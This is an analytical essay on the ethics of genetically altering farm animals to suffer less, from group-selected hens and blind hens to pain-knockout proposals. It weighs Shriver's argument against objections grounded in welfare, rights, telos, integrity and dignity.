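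Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports an experiment with White Leghorns that began in 1982. He housed each cock's daughters together and kept or rejected the whole family based on the group's performance. A family with a vicious pecker would lose birds and eggs, so the pecker's relatives were not bred. The annual death rate in the selected line fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth.

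*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that the birds lived nine to a cage and that deaths in the sixth generation were about as low as among unselected hens living alone. The review takes the speed of the change as a sign that hens differ greatly in the genes that affect their cagemates. It describes a similar result in flour beetles, where selecting whole groups changed population size but selecting individuals did not.

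The drop in deaths is too large to dismiss easily. Still, the control hens lived one to a cage, so they show how low deaths can go without cagemates, but not how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages that year. The starting death rate of 68 per cent was also extreme, and a farm with fewer deaths at the outset would gain less.

Muir set out to improve the hens' "adaptability and well-being" in large cages, so he was openly fitting the bird to the housing. The hens could still see and feel pain. They had fewer injuries because their cagemates attacked them less, and it is difficult to see what they had lost, unless attacking other hens is valuable to a hen. But low mortality does not make the cage a good place to live, because a calm hen sharing it with eight others still has nowhere to dust-bathe.

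### What gene editors have made, and what regulators allow

Researchers have concentrated on diseases and painful farm procedures. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Genome editing and farmed animal breeding* (2021) lists horn removal, tail docking and castration as operations that editing might replace. Hornless cattle were among the most advanced projects, because the genetic variants that prevent horns occur naturally and appear to have no bad side effects. Breeders could also produce hornless cattle by ordinary crossing, but that might take decades and lose some of the traits that dairy farmers want.

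The best-known disease project targets porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS), a viral disease that makes pigs vulnerable to other infections. The virus needs a particular receptor to enter pig cells. Genus, a British breeding company, worked with the Roslin Institute to remove a gene involved in making that receptor, and the virus can no longer infect the pigs. The Pig Site's *From CRISPR to consumer confidence* (2026) quotes the geneticist Alison Van Eenennaam as saying that such a complete result from a single gene is relatively rare, because most economically important traits depend on many genes. This is one reason to doubt that gene editing could easily remove something as complicated as a hen's urge to peck.

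The US Food and Drug Administration approved the PRRS-resistant pigs for food in 2025. Food Tank reported that Genus did not expect to sell them before 2026 and first wanted approval in at least Mexico, Canada and Japan. In March 2026, The Pig Site still described the pigs as moving closer to commercial use. The agency had earlier approved a fast-growing salmon and a pig less likely to cause allergic reactions. Food Tank mentions no approval for a hornless cow or for a pig that does not need castrating.

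England was further behind. A 2023 law on "precision breeding" opened the way for edited plants and animals, but according to The Ecologist's *Gene edited meat 'on dinner plates soon'* (2026), the government had not authorised the sale of edited farm animals by late May 2026. New legislation was possible within weeks, but it would not apply in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. The campaign group Beyond GM had challenged the rules for edited plants in the High Court, partly over labelling, and was waiting for a judgment.

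Research continues even without permission to sell the animals. Mark Stevens, then Roslin's interim director, told The Ecologist that 925 genetically altered chicks, 70 pigs and 46 sheep were born in the institute's care in 2025. Scientists there say their edited animals have been no less healthy than others. New Zealand's record looks worse. Claire Bleakley, who campaigns against genetic modification, reviewed years of reports from a state-owned research centre and found cases of chronic foot problems, pneumonia and fused organs. The centre's 2023 report mentions a calf born blind, possibly because of the edit.

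Some gene-editing mistakes are harder to notice. A researcher who checked the whole genome of edited hornless cattle found antibiotic-resistance DNA from the laboratory. Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth told The Ecologist that the discovery was "sort of an accident", since regulators do not always require such a check.

These animals differ from the ones Shriver proposed in what they can still feel.

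| Change | What it prevents | Can the animal still feel pain? | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornless cattle | Cutting or burning off horns | Yes | Animals exist |
| Pigs that need no castration | Castration, often without painkillers | Yes | Research |
| PRRS-resistant pigs | One disease and the infections that follow it | Yes | US approval in 2025 |
| Muir's hens | Injury by cagemates | Yes | Bred experimentally |
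| Blind hens | Injury by flockmates, at the cost of sight | Yes | Experimental flocks |
| P311 knockout | Minding pain, whatever causes it | Detects it, but may not mind it | Mice only |

A hornless cow that breaks a leg suffers as much as any other cow. She limps, which alerts the farmer, and she can still show it if the barn is bad for her. An animal that did not mind pain would not suffer from the broken leg, but would also give the farmer less reason to treat it. Hornless cattle are often cited in favour of disenhancement, and they are good evidence that editing can spare animals pain. But they are no evidence that removing the capacity for pain is safe or acceptable, since nobody has tried that on a farm animal.

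Some proposals are harder to classify, such as the chickens with stronger leg bones and the heat-tolerant cattle that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics mentions. These animals could still feel pain, though they would probably suffer less. But the Council worries that animals bred to tolerate poor conditions will look healthy and so hide how bad the conditions are. A heat-tolerant cow might be comfortable, or she might be uncomfortable and still produce milk, and a farmer could not tell which from the milk yield.

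### Whether hardier animals get less space

Critics often predict that farmers will respond to hardier animals by packing them in more tightly. The Nuffield Council raised this concern about disease resistance in 2021, and again in a later briefing to Parliament. Friends of the Earth has said the same about disease-resistant pigs and hornless cattle. Neither offers data on what farmers have done, and there could hardly be any yet, because so little edited livestock has reached farms.

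The economic reasoning is nevertheless fairly strong. Each hen a farmer adds to a barn lays eggs but reduces the number he gets from the others, because crowding causes stress, injury and death. Adding hens is profitable until the loss equals the gain, so an alteration that reduces these losses raises the most profitable number of hens.

Ali's experiment supports one step of this. Crowding and flock size affected the performance of blind hens less than that of sighted ones, so an egg producer with blind hens would have less to lose by crowding them. But the experiment didn't test what producers would do, and its housing was roomy. Even its more crowded birds had more than twice the space of hens in a conventional American battery cage, which gives each hen a little over 400 square centimetres. Muir's result supports the same step, since by the sixth generation a hen in a cage of nine was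 about as likely to survive as a hen alone.

Breeding companies reply that they have no interest in making animals ill. Craig Lewis, who works for Genus's pig division and chairs a European forum of breeders, told The Ecologist that there is no point in faster growth if the animals go lame. This is reassuring about harms that cost the farmer money, but much less so about crowding, because a pig can be miserable in a packed pen and still reach its slaughter weight on time. Disease resistance widens the gap between welfare and profit by removing one of the ways bad conditions cost the farmer money.

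The risk of denser herds also depends on what farmers already do. Most dairy farms remove horns, so a cow born without them needs as much room as the cow she replaces. The same is true of a pig that needs no castration. These edits replace an operation, so there is little reason to expect them to lead to crowding. PRRS is different because farmers still pay for it, about $1.2 billion a year across the American pork industry from 2016 to 2020, according to a university estimate cited by Food Tank. Other diseases would still discourage overcrowding, and a legal minimum of space per animal would prevent it wherever inspectors enforced the rule. The PRRS pigs should provide the first real test, if someone records how many pigs farmers keep per pen before and after they switch.

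## The argument for altering the animal, premise by premise

The danger that farmers will crowd hardier animals is one of several open facts on which the case for disenhancement depends. The best-known version of that case is Adam Shriver's, from 2009. It concerns livestock without the affective side of pain, and because he numbered his premises it is easy to see which fact matters where. In slightly shortened form, Shriver argues:

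1. We should prevent unnecessary suffering when we can.
2. Intensive farms cause a great deal of unnecessary suffering.
3. They would cause less if farmers replaced today's animals with ones engineered not to mind pain.
4. Too few people will become vegetarian to end the suffering that way.
5. People would eat the engineered animals if doing so freed them from responsibility for suffering and did not burden them much.
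6. Farmers can raise such animals without burdening people much.
7. So, given 2 to 6, replacing the animals would prevent unnecessary suffering.

From 1 and 7 he concludes that we ought to replace them.

Only premise 1 is purely moral. Premise 2 combines a fact about farms with the judgement that the suffering is unnecessary, which Shriver takes from the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer holds that we should give equal weight to similar interests, whoever has them, and an animal's interest in avoiding a life of suffering is presumably stronger than a diner's interest in a particular taste. Premises 3 to 6 are empirical. Shriver says that any of them could turn out false and claims only that the conclusion is likely enough to be worth investigating, which the evidence supports. His abstract goes further, saying that everyone concerned with animal welfare should agree to the replacement.

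Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Premise 7 describes one way to do what premise 1 requires, but if better housing would prevent the same suffering, building it would satisfy premise 1 just as well. Shriver therefore needs a further premise, that no better way is available, and premise 4 rules out only vegetarianism. He discusses housing in a footnote, where he says it is promising that Californians had recently voted to give laying hens more space, but adds that egg producers expected to lose business to cheaper eggs from other states.

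That gap matters because most of his critics wanted to change the farm. When Shriver repeated the proposal in *The New York Times* in 2010, Mardi Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the sensible response was to "change the system, not the animals". The philosopher Jean Kazez reprinted Mellon's letter and others on her blog, in *Letters on Shriver* (2010).

### Whether less suffering is enough

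Shriver wants premise 1 to be acceptable to nearly everyone. He quotes John Rawls, who wrote that any ethical theory worth our attention takes consequences into account when judging what is right. If the replacement had the best results, a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences alone, would have a decisive reason to favour it. Someone who believes in rights would have at least some reason to favour it, though other considerations might outweigh that reason.

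The legal philosopher Ori Herstein, in *Is Genetically Engineering Animals to Feel No Pain a Moral Solution?*, accepts that a world with less pain would be better, other things being equal. But he objects that animals matter morally largely because they can feel pain and pleasure, so removing much of that capacity also removes much of the reason to care about them. He thinks this makes the moral problem disappear without solving it. He compares it to ending the oppression of a minority by engineering its members to have effectively lobotomised children, though he admits the comparison is not entirely charitable.

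This objection is stronger the more the engineers remove. It applies to Comstock's non-conscious bird, which has no interests left to consider. It applies less to Shriver's pig. She could still be frightened, hungry or content, so she would still count morally and the farmer would still have reasons to treat her well. A utilitarian might also say that dissolving a problem is sometimes fine. If doctors could prevent migraines for good, nobody would complain that they had merely removed the capacity for migraine. The analogy with the minority seems strong mainly because lobotomy would take away much more than the capacity to suffer.

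### Whether the altered animals would suffer less

Premise 3 is about farm animals, but researchers have tested the knockouts only in mice. If they worked in pigs, a confined sow would no longer mind her damaged joints, and the slow deaths that sometimes follow botched slaughter would be much less terrible. Shriver thinks the total gain would be enormous because intensive farms hold so many animals.

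Shriver concedes that people might treat the animals more carelessly or cruelly, which would shrink the gain. He says the danger depends on how much the knockout removes. The anterior cingulate, the brain region he has in mind, also plays a part in anxiety, depression and the pain of social rejection. Rough handling would do less harm if the knockout dulled all of these as well as pain, but if it dulled only pain, the animals would still feel as much fear, and probably more often. The P311 knockout, his best candidate, seems to be the narrower and, on his account, riskier kind, since the mice still disliked feeling ill.

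Kazez thinks he should worry more. In *Knock Out Meat (continued)* (2009), she argues that the animals would probably still feel some pain, so rougher handling would hurt them as well as frighten them. She expects that even teaching workers that the new livestock felt less pain, rather than none, would loosen their inhibitions. She also cites livestock-handling expert Temple Grandin's point that some pain-relieving brain operations also cause erratic behaviour, so cattle might be frightened by their own behaviour or each other's.

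People might plausibly treat animals worse if they believed the animals were insensitive to pain, but neither Kazez nor Shriver cites a study of this, and nobody can say how large the effect would be. It may be small on farms where workers already castrate piglets without painkillers.

### Whether people would give up meat, or eat the altered kind

Premise 4 is almost certainly true as written, because it says only that there will be too few vegetarians to end factory farming completely. Shriver notes that Americans ate 190 pounds of meat each in 1975 and 222 pounds in 2007, although a survey had found 4.7 million vegetarians. But he also says that his argument depends on a stronger claim, that people are more likely to accept engineered meat than to give up meat, and that the reduction in suffering would make up for the other drawbacks. His figures bear on whether people will give up meat,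 but not on whether they will accept engineered meat.

By 2018 that forecast looked a little less secure. Shriver and McConnachie report that the American milk market shrank by $1 billion between 2011 and 2015, while sales of almond milk rose by 250 per cent. They concede that a large shift to plant-based food, or to meat grown from cells, would be ethically better than editing animals, partly because it would also reduce pollution and land use. The Rumpus' *Livestock Without Pain* (2009), citing *New Scientist*, reports that Singer said freeing animals from pain would not by itself make intensive farming acceptable, because cruelty is not its only fault.

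Shriver and McConnachie nevertheless want the research to continue. They argue that laboratories are going to edit livestock for human benefit anyway, so people who care about welfare should make sure that welfare is among the goals. This is a better argument than the one from 2009 because it doesn't require anyone to predict what people will eat. But it justifies less, since you can accept it and still oppose making animals that do not mind pain.

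In another letter in Kazez's collection, N. Ann Davis, a philosopher at Pomona College, drew attention to an assumption in premise 4. She proposed genetically engineering humans to get less pleasure from meat and more from tofu. She probably didn't mean it seriously, but her proposal shows that Shriver treats human tastes as fixed and the nature of pigs as adjustable, although both are partly inherited and neither is easy to change. Kazez answered that Davis's letter might make people ashamed, but billions of animals would go on living exactly as before.

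A commenter on *Letters on Shriver* turned Kazez's realism against her. Capitalism will always produce a lower class with hard lives, they wrote, so by the same reasoning we should start developing people suited to menial labour, like the Deltas and Epsilons of *Brave New World*. Her realism is reasonable advice for someone who wants to help animals this year, but it leaves open how sure we must be that a wrong will continue before altering its victims becomes a reasonable response.

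Premise 5, that people would eat the engineered animals, has mixed support. Shriver points out that engineered meat, unlike vegetarianism, does not threaten the profits of large companies that are good at shaping public opinion, and that some of these companies might even advertise it as pain-free. The survey evidence is less favorable. An early survey cited in Thompson's *Research ethics for animal biotechnology* found that more people had ethical objections to genetic engineering in animals than in humans. A British study found that people accepted it more readily for medical research than for food.

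Shriver and McConnachie reply that pollsters have asked about genetic modification in general, which may bring headless chickens to mind. They describe experiments in which disgust alone affected moral judgement. In one, volunteers hypnotised to feel disgust at particular words judged actions more harshly when the descriptions contained those words. In their own preliminary online survey, most participants accepted genetic modification to make cows hornless, and people seemed more favourable when told that the purpose was welfare.

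That is encouraging for hornless cattle, but Shriver and McConnachie expect people to react very differently to painless animals. The support for premise 5 is therefore stronger for mild edits than for the painless animals in Shriver's argument.

### Bruises and other costs

Premise 6 is about whether farmers could use the animals without much trouble or expense. Grandin has found that well-treated animals arrive at slaughter with fewer bruises, which improves the meat. An animal that did not mind pain might bruise more, making its meat worse or more expensive.

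Shriver answers that his knockouts would still react to an injury when it happened, so they would protect themselves in many situations. He admits that they might be worse at learning to avoid harm, and that farmers might need to take extra precautions. But stress lowers the quality of meat, so animals that suffered less might be worth more.

The first part of this answer conflicts with his evidence. The P311 mice persuaded him because they failed to avoid the place where they had been hurt. If that is the right test, an animal that passes it will be bad at avoiding a sharp gate or an aggressive penmate, and better knockouts would probably make this worse.

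His replies about safety are more convincing. Knocking out a protein that ordinary animals have is unlikely to make the meat toxic, though he would still test it. An escaped animal would be at a disadvantage in the wild because it learns poorly. He answers the complaint that such animals are unnatural with an example from Singer and Jim Mason: farmers already raise turkeys with breasts so large that they can reproduce only by artificial insemination.

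### Regan's worse-off principle

A utilitarian can easily accept this argument. Tom Regan, the best-known defender of animal rights, could not, because he held that mammals and birds have a right not to be harmed for the benefit of others, which makes farming them for food wrong whether or not they suffer. Shriver replied in 2009 that if people will go on farming animals, the choice is between violating their rights while making them suffer and violating their rights without making them suffer. He doubted that most believers in rights, given that choice, would strongly object to altering the animals.

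In 2018 Shriver and McConnachie supported this with Regan's own worse-off principle, which applies when we must override the rights of one of two groups, A or B. If overriding A's rights would leave some members of A worse off than any member of B would be if we overrode B's rights instead, we should override B's. Here A is ordinary livestock and B is altered livestock. Farmers kill both, but ordinary animals suffer more before they die, so if we must farm one group, it should be the altered animals.

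The weak point is the phrase "if we have to". Regan meant the principle for cases where someone's rights will be overridden whatever we do, and a society can stop raising pigs. Shriver and McConnachie acknowledge this, calling it an "imagined forced choice" and saying that a believer in animal rights would never accept altered livestock as the place to stop. Under the principle, one wrong is worse than the other, but neither is permissible. The argument also depends on premise 4 again, because the choice is forced only if people are certain to keep farming.

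They also acknowledge that the research might violate rights, and answer that editing happens in embryos, long before the animal can feel anything. This answer seems too quick, because the P311 study depended on hurting mice, and nobody could show that a pig does not mind pain without hurting some pigs that might mind it.

### Rollin's principle of conservation of welfare

Bernard Rollin proposed a limit on what breeders may do to an animal, and Shriver adopted it. According to Thompson, Rollin's 1986 paper "The Frankenstein Thing" contained two principles. The first, the conservation of welfare, was that biotechnology should not cause animals more suffering or frustration than traditionally bred ones experience. The second was that people should use biotechnology to make animals less likely to suffer where they will live. Rollin drew an uncontroversial conclusion from the second principle,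 that engineering healthier animals is fine, and a very controversial one, that there is nothing wrong with making animals less capable of the suffering that humans inflict on them.

The conservation principle has had several wordings. In 1995 Rollin compared engineered animals with their parent stock "in terms of suffering". Rollin (1996), in *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture*, recommended the principle as a moral rule for genetic engineers. As Shriver quotes it, the 1996 version says that the animals should be no worse off than the parent stock would be without the engineering, and ideally better off, but does not mention suffering. A hen that has lost a pleasure but gained no pain satisfies the 1995 version but may fail the 1996 one.

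Shriver (2020), in *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock*, returned to the narrower test. His version requires that any animal modified with genetic technology for purposes other than research suffer no more than its parent stock did before the modification. He dropped Rollin's reference to inserting new genetic material because gene editing often inserts none. His version also allows exceptions, for instance to prevent a catastrophe.

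One objection is that this principle holds gene editors to a stricter standard than ordinary breeders, who have produced chickens that grow so fast that their welfare suffers. Shriver replies that we should then raise the standard for breeders. He also wants the principle written into law, because a single producer who made an edit that raised profits and lowered welfare would undercut the rest, and most would eventually have to copy the edit. Consumers might take years or decades to notice.

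He had worried in 2009 that approving one engineered animal would lead to many edits made purely for profit. Regulators had not approved any for food at that time, but they since have, so the case for such a rule no longer depends on his original proposal.

The principle requires only that edited animals fare no worse than their parent stock, so breeders of the chickens with the worst lives could comply without improving anything. Shriver also accepts an edit that lowers welfare if a second edit raises it by at least as much, and he lists a reduced capacity to suffer among the most powerful offsets. A company could in principle breed a chicken whose legs fail under her weight, dull her pain, and still satisfy the principle. Shriver calls such offsets much more speculative than disease resistance and says it would be hard to be certain they had really improved the animal's welfare, but that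 is a practical barrier that better science might remove.

### Webster's argument from blind hens

John Webster thinks that conclusions like these discredit the premises. He is arguing against the welfare-only view, which holds that only animals' welfare matters in how we treat them. Sandøe and colleagues reconstruct his argument in four steps. If the welfare-only view is true, we must regard any alteration that improves farm animals' welfare as superior to the way farmers treat them now. Breeding blind hens is such an alteration. But it is not superior to what farmers do now. So the welfare-only view is false.

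The second step is probably false for real blind hens, given how the chicks fared in the later studies. Sandøe and colleagues do not want to rely on this, because another disenhancement might succeed where blindness fails, and Webster could then repeat the argument. They focus on the third step, for which they find little support. Thompson has said that most people think it is wrong to create blind hens, but a moral premise needs more support than common opinion.

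They also argue that blind hens might be better than the status quo and still be the wrong choice, because something better than both is possible. They compare blind hens to the enriched cage, which may be the least bad housing now available but can still be opposed on the ground that it delays a free-range system with equally few deaths. A lesser fix can take away the money and urgency behind a better one. So someone who cares only about welfare can reject blind hens for the sake of hens' long-term welfare.

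Sandøe and colleagues think the welfare-only view can reject blind hens only if researchers would be likely to find a better solution without them, and using the hens would be likely, not just possibly able, to hinder that search. Otherwise, they accept that the view approves of the hens, and they put the burden on opponents to explain why anyone should prefer more suffering.

It is hard to say how often the second condition holds. Shriver and McConnachie discuss the similar complaint that welfare improvements put a "band-aid" on farming and make the public complacent. They call such claims highly speculative, and suggest that thinking about welfare might equally lead people to demand more improvements. The review *CRISPR mediated PRRS resistant pigs* takes the danger seriously in the current case of disease-resistant pigs, and warns against using that resistance as a reason to spend less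 on space, ventilation or staff. Nobody has yet measured the effect, though. If Shriver and McConnachie are right to dismiss such speculation, Sandøe and colleagues cannot reject blind hens on the grounds they give.

The reply also doesn't explain why most people recoil, since few of them are thinking about research budgets for hen housing. Sandøe and colleagues explain the reaction with the philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction between the everyday rules we live by and the critical thinking we use to examine them. Quick technical fixes for biological problems usually fail, so a habit of distrusting them serves us well. But if a particular fix really did improve welfare and nothing better was available, the habit would, on reflection, be no reason to refuse it. Anyone who accepts this and still finds the blind hen repugnant agrees with Webster that something besides welfare matters.

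### An illustrative example with numbers

Much of this disagreement comes from what people count as welfare. As an illustration, suppose a hen has a need to dust-bathe of strength *n*, and her conditions meet it to degree *c*. If *n* is greater than *c*, she suffers by *n* − *c*. Otherwise she does not suffer. Her satisfaction is the smaller of *n* and *c*, because she cannot enjoy more dust-bathing than she wants or more than the barn allows.

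The animal's need, *n*, starts at 10, and the quality of the barn, *c*, starts at 4. A breeder could reduce *n* to 4 at a cost of 1, or a builder could raise *c* to 10 at a cost of 6.

| | *n* | *c* | Suffering | Satisfaction | Satisfaction minus suffering | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen and barn as they are | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Weaken the need | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Improve the barn | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

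Someone who counts only suffering sees no difference between the two results and will choose the cheaper one, altering the hen. The cost gap is invented but has a basis. As Shriver notes, breeders pay for a genetic change once and then breed from the altered animals, whereas better housing costs money for every hen.

If we also count satisfaction, improving the barn does twice as much for each hen as weakening the need, raising satisfaction minus suffering by 12 rather than 6. But improving the barn costs 6 per hen, and altering the hen costs 1. With 100 hens and a budget of 100, altering every hen yields a total gain of 600, while improving conditions for the 16 hens the budget covers yields 192. With a budget of 600, improving the barn for all of them yields 1,200, and altering them still yields only 600. Counting satisfaction therefore changes the best outcome, but not what a benefactor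 with little money will do. At these prices, a unit of satisfaction would have to count more than five times as much as a unit of suffering before the barn gave the better return.

A hen with no need at all would score 0. That is worse than either improvement but better than the ordinary hen's −2, so even someone who counts satisfaction would prefer her to the ordinary hen.

The example also shows that a lesser fix can block a better one even if no one becomes complacent. Once the breeder has weakened the need to 4, improving the barn from 4 to 10 achieves nothing, because the hen no longer wants what the improvement adds. To reach a score of 10, someone would have to bring back the old kind of hen and improve the barn. That would raise the score by 6 at a cost of at least 6, whereas improving the barn first would have raised it by 12 for the same money. Each step is sensible by this criterion,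 but together they leave the hen at 4.

Rollin's 1995 principle allows something worse. Suppose the breeder weakens the need only to 7, and the farmer then crowds the barn until *c* falls to 1. The hen's suffering is 6, the same as her parents', but her satisfaction has fallen from 4 to 1. Milligan (2022), in *Animal Telos and Preference Adaptation*, agrees that a pragmatic concern for welfare might justify changing what livestock need, but argues that Rollin's approach leaves out some important harms. Lost satisfaction would be an obvious candidate for one of them.

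The example fits a drive like dust-bathing better than it fits pain. A hen gets real pleasure from a dust bath, but a sow probably gets little from having joints that don't hurt. If she gets almost none, then weakening her sensitivity to pain and improving her stall are about equally good for her, and the cheaper change is the better choice on any budget. Shriver chose the kind of suffering for which the welfare-only case for altering the animal is strongest. The case for altering a hen so that she no longer wants to dust-bathe would be weaker.

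## Objections that the altered animal is harmed or wronged

A hen altered so that she no longer wants to dust-bathe avoids the frustration of being unable to, but she also loses the pleasure of doing it. People who favour the alteration count the lost pleasure as one drawback among several. Some critics think this loss means the alteration harms her. Others say the alteration wrongs her even if she never feels any worse.

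### Pleasures the altered animal cannot have

Monsó and Hintze's *For their own good?* makes the fullest case that an altered animal loses something good. They imagine Wilbur, a pig whom researchers altered as an embryo so that he never feels pain, fear, frustration, boredom, grief or any other unpleasant feeling. He has lost far more than Shriver's pig, which only stops minding pain. Monsó and Hintze grant that Wilbur can still notice an injury and learn to avoid its cause. That assumption may be too generous, since the P311 mice didn't learn to avoid the room where formalin had hurt them.

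Even so, Monsó and Hintze doubt that Wilbur would enjoy life as much as an ordinary pig. One reason is that, in Hintze's "Waves of Welfare" model, an animal's welfare rises and falls over time, and it needs some lows to experience the highs fully. The other is flow, the pleasure of complete absorption in a skilled activity such as dancing or playing an instrument. Psychologists place flow between boredom, when a task is too easy, and anxiety, when it is too hard. A grazing cow, for example, has the skill to eat grass, but doing so doesn't challenge her. Monsó and Hintze speculate that a task is a challenge only if it can cause frustration or fear, in which case Wilbur could never experience flow.

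Neither reason is secure. Monsó and Hintze acknowledge rival theories on which good and bad feelings vary independently, and Shriver and McConnachie side with those theories. They cite people who feel pleasure but no pain, and people with anhedonia, who feel no pleasure but can certainly suffer. This is good evidence about Shriver's pig but weaker about Wilbur, because people born without pain can still be bored, frightened or disappointed.

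Monsó and Hintze also think that unpleasant feelings give animals access to goods other than pleasure, including social relationships, individuality, meaning and political participation. Anger protects an animal from mistreatment by others, and boredom keeps it engaged with its surroundings. Political participation could mean that a pig shows people what it objects to by struggling against its handler. Wilbur would never struggle because he objected to something. Someone who judges welfare by feelings alone will count these goods only if they feel good.

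Monsó and Hintze accept that disenhanced animals would be better off than farm animals are now. They object that the animals would be worse off than they could be on a better farm. A sow in a narrow stall has no chance of flow, altered or not, so the objection doesn't show that an unaltered sow is better off than an altered one in the same conditions. It does give a reason to spend research money on improving the stall. The objection is stronger for deeper changes, because better housing could then do less to improve the animal's life.

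### How badly people judge lives unlike their own

In the most common version of the lost-good objection, people imagine being blind, think how much they would miss, and conclude that a blind hen must be badly off. Shriver and McConnachie reply that research on disabled people gives good reason to distrust this kind of reasoning.

Shriver and McConnachie cite a 1996 review by Diener and Diener, which found that blind people and people with quadriplegia or other severe spinal injuries reported significant levels of happiness. Disabled people so often rate their quality of life far above what outsiders predict that researchers call this "the disability paradox". Shriver and McConnachie suggest that outsiders imagine the shock of losing an ability and overestimate how much the ability matters. Outsiders may also forget why an activity is good. Shriver and McConnachie quote Campbell and Stramondo,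 who say that activities are good because they bring pleasure, strengthen a relationship or amount to an achievement, and that most disabilities close off only some of the ways to get these things.

Shriver and McConnachie admit that not all of this research applies to livestock. Hens do not face social stigma or come to value blindness as a release from other people's ideas of normality. The two authors conclude only that we should not assume without evidence that a blind hen or a hornless cow has a worse life.

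That is a sensible rule, but there is now evidence about blind chickens, and the chicks that bumped into walls and struggled to find food were not doing well. The point about other ways to get the same goods is also weaker for hens. A blind person who cannot enjoy a painting can listen to music, and has language, tools and other people to help, but a blind hen in a bare barn has few alternatives and little help.

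The research also undermines some of the optimism about altered animals. If people are poor judges of lives unlike their own, they may be wrong to think that a pig that doesn't mind pain has a good life. The pig can't correct them, as disabled people can when outsiders misjudge their lives.

Some people argue that a disability is a mismatch between a person and their surroundings, not a defect in the person. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics applies this idea to farm animals, suggesting that an inability to feel pain may be very good for an animal on a factory farm, even though we would call it a disability elsewhere. That seems possible. But changing the surroundings can also reduce a mismatch, and disability campaigners have mostly used the idea to argue for changing buildings and institutions. The mismatch justifies altering the animal only if there is some further reason to leave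 the farm as it is.

### Why Rollin allowed changes to telos

Webster uses Rollin's term telos to argue for leaving an animal's nature alone, but Rollin did not use it that way. In a 1998 definition that Shriver and McConnachie quote, he limited telos to the inherited needs and interests whose satisfaction or frustration matters to the animal.

Sandøe and colleagues quote Rollin's clearest statement, from 1995: "Telos is not sacred; what is sacred are the interests that follow from it." For Rollin, a farmer whose pigs want to root in soil must not frustrate that interest. But he saw no moral problem with a breeder removing the wish to root if this made the pigs happier and did not harm or endanger people, other animals or the environment. The farmer could then keep the new pigs on concrete without violating their telos, at least with respect to rooting.

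To object to blind hens that fare better than sighted ones, Webster therefore needs a stronger claim than Rollin's. He has to be a perfectionist who judges a hen's life by the abilities typical of her species or of her jungle-fowl ancestors. Sandøe and colleagues say that other writers who appeal to telos or integrity against blind hens rely on a similar standard without really defending it.

The claim needs a standard to compare the hen with, and it is hard to find one. A neutered cat has lost something because it was once intact, but a hen that was blind from the start has lost nothing, so Webster has to compare her with her kind. Shriver and McConnachie point out that a species has no fixed essence. Its typical behaviour changes over time, and many of its members are unusual at any moment. If the standard is jungle fowl, ordinary laying hens already fall short, since breeders have made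 many strains much less inclined to sit on their eggs. If it is the parent stock, the standard changes with every generation, and a series of small changes could lead to almost any animal.

A perfectionist could reply that we don't need a fixed essence to see that something is wrong with a bird that cannot fly because of a broken wing. That is true, and it may be enough to show that a blind hen is a poor specimen of a hen. But Webster still has to show that being a poor specimen is bad for the hen, apart from any fear, hunger or frustration it causes.

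Rollin's principle would allow a breeder to remove a hen's urge to peck but gives a strong reason not to remove the sight that guides it. Sandøe and colleagues say that blind hens have a different telos from sighted ones, so using them does not disrespect it. But if telos consists of needs and interests, as Rollin said, a real blind hen keeps most of a sighted hen's telos, including the wish to peck and to be with other hens, and is less able to satisfy it.

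His principle doesn't obviously allow Comstock's non-conscious bird either. Rollin accepted changes that make animals happier, and a bird with no experiences isn't happy.

### Integrity and dignity

*Brave New Birds* (Bovenkerk, Brom and Van Den Bergh, 2002) asks whether there would be anything wrong with "quasi-chickens", engineered humps of living chicken flesh that do nothing but lay eggs. Presumably these would have no feelings or wants, so we could not object that they miss any pleasure or that their telos is frustrated. Many people still find the idea disturbing, and animal ethicists use the concept of integrity to explain why.

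*Ethical perspectives on modifying animals* (Bovenkerk, 2020) uses Rutgers and Heeger's definition of integrity, under which an animal must be whole and intact, have the balance typical of its species, and be able to sustain itself in surroundings that suit that species. A dog with a docked tail is no longer intact. Belgian Blue cattle, a heavily muscled breed, do not meet the last condition because the cows can no longer give birth naturally.

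Bovenkerk concludes that integrity depends mainly on the intention behind an act, so it is not a purely biological standard. People say a dog's integrity is violated when its owner has its tail docked for looks, but not when a vet docks it for medical reasons. This makes the standard hard to apply to farm animals. Editing calves to be hornless spares them a painful operation to remove their horns, much as a vet might act for a dog's good, but they would need that operation only because farmers want cows without horns.

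Bovenkerk acknowledges weaknesses in the idea of integrity. It judges an animal against its species as it would appear in nature, which she calls an ideal image, and ethicists have struggled to give a conclusive reason for using that standard. She still wants integrity to count in public decisions, as it did when a Dutch committee used it as one of its tests for licensing genetic modification of animals. If only welfare counts, she argues, the process favours people who are eager to use new technology and shuts out more cautious people. That is a good reason to listen to the cautious people, but it doesn't show that anyone has wronged the quasi-chicken.

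Gavrell Ortiz (2004), in *Beyond Welfare*, denies that removing a capacity always harms an animal's welfare or always violates its integrity. The paper argues instead that respect for an animal's dignity gives us a reason not to engineer it so that it cannot develop the functions normal for its species, even if the change improves its welfare. This reason is defeasible, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it, so it doesn't rule out every edit. Sparing a cow the pain of dehorning might easily outweigh the loss of its horns' functions, while a hen's loss of sight would presumably be much harder to outweigh.

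### The resonance constraint

Shriver and McConnachie object that an animal could never care about integrity or dignity. They rely on the resonance constraint from the literature on human well-being, which holds that nothing is good for a being unless it can in some way engage that being. The philosopher Peter Railton defended the constraint in 1986, writing that what is valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Otherwise we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The idea of its own integrity cannot engage a pig in the way that warmth, food and company can.

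Railton's proviso seems to leave a loophole, because a fully rational and aware pig might value its integrity. Shriver and McConnachie contrast this pig with a woman who looks back at her twenty-year-old self and thinks she should have pursued a career in music. The woman is correcting a mistake about experiences she really does value, whereas a pig would need concepts far beyond any actual pig's to value dignity. They argue that if such a pig's values could determine what is good for actual pigs, we would also have to allow that things utterly alien to human beings might determine what is good for us.

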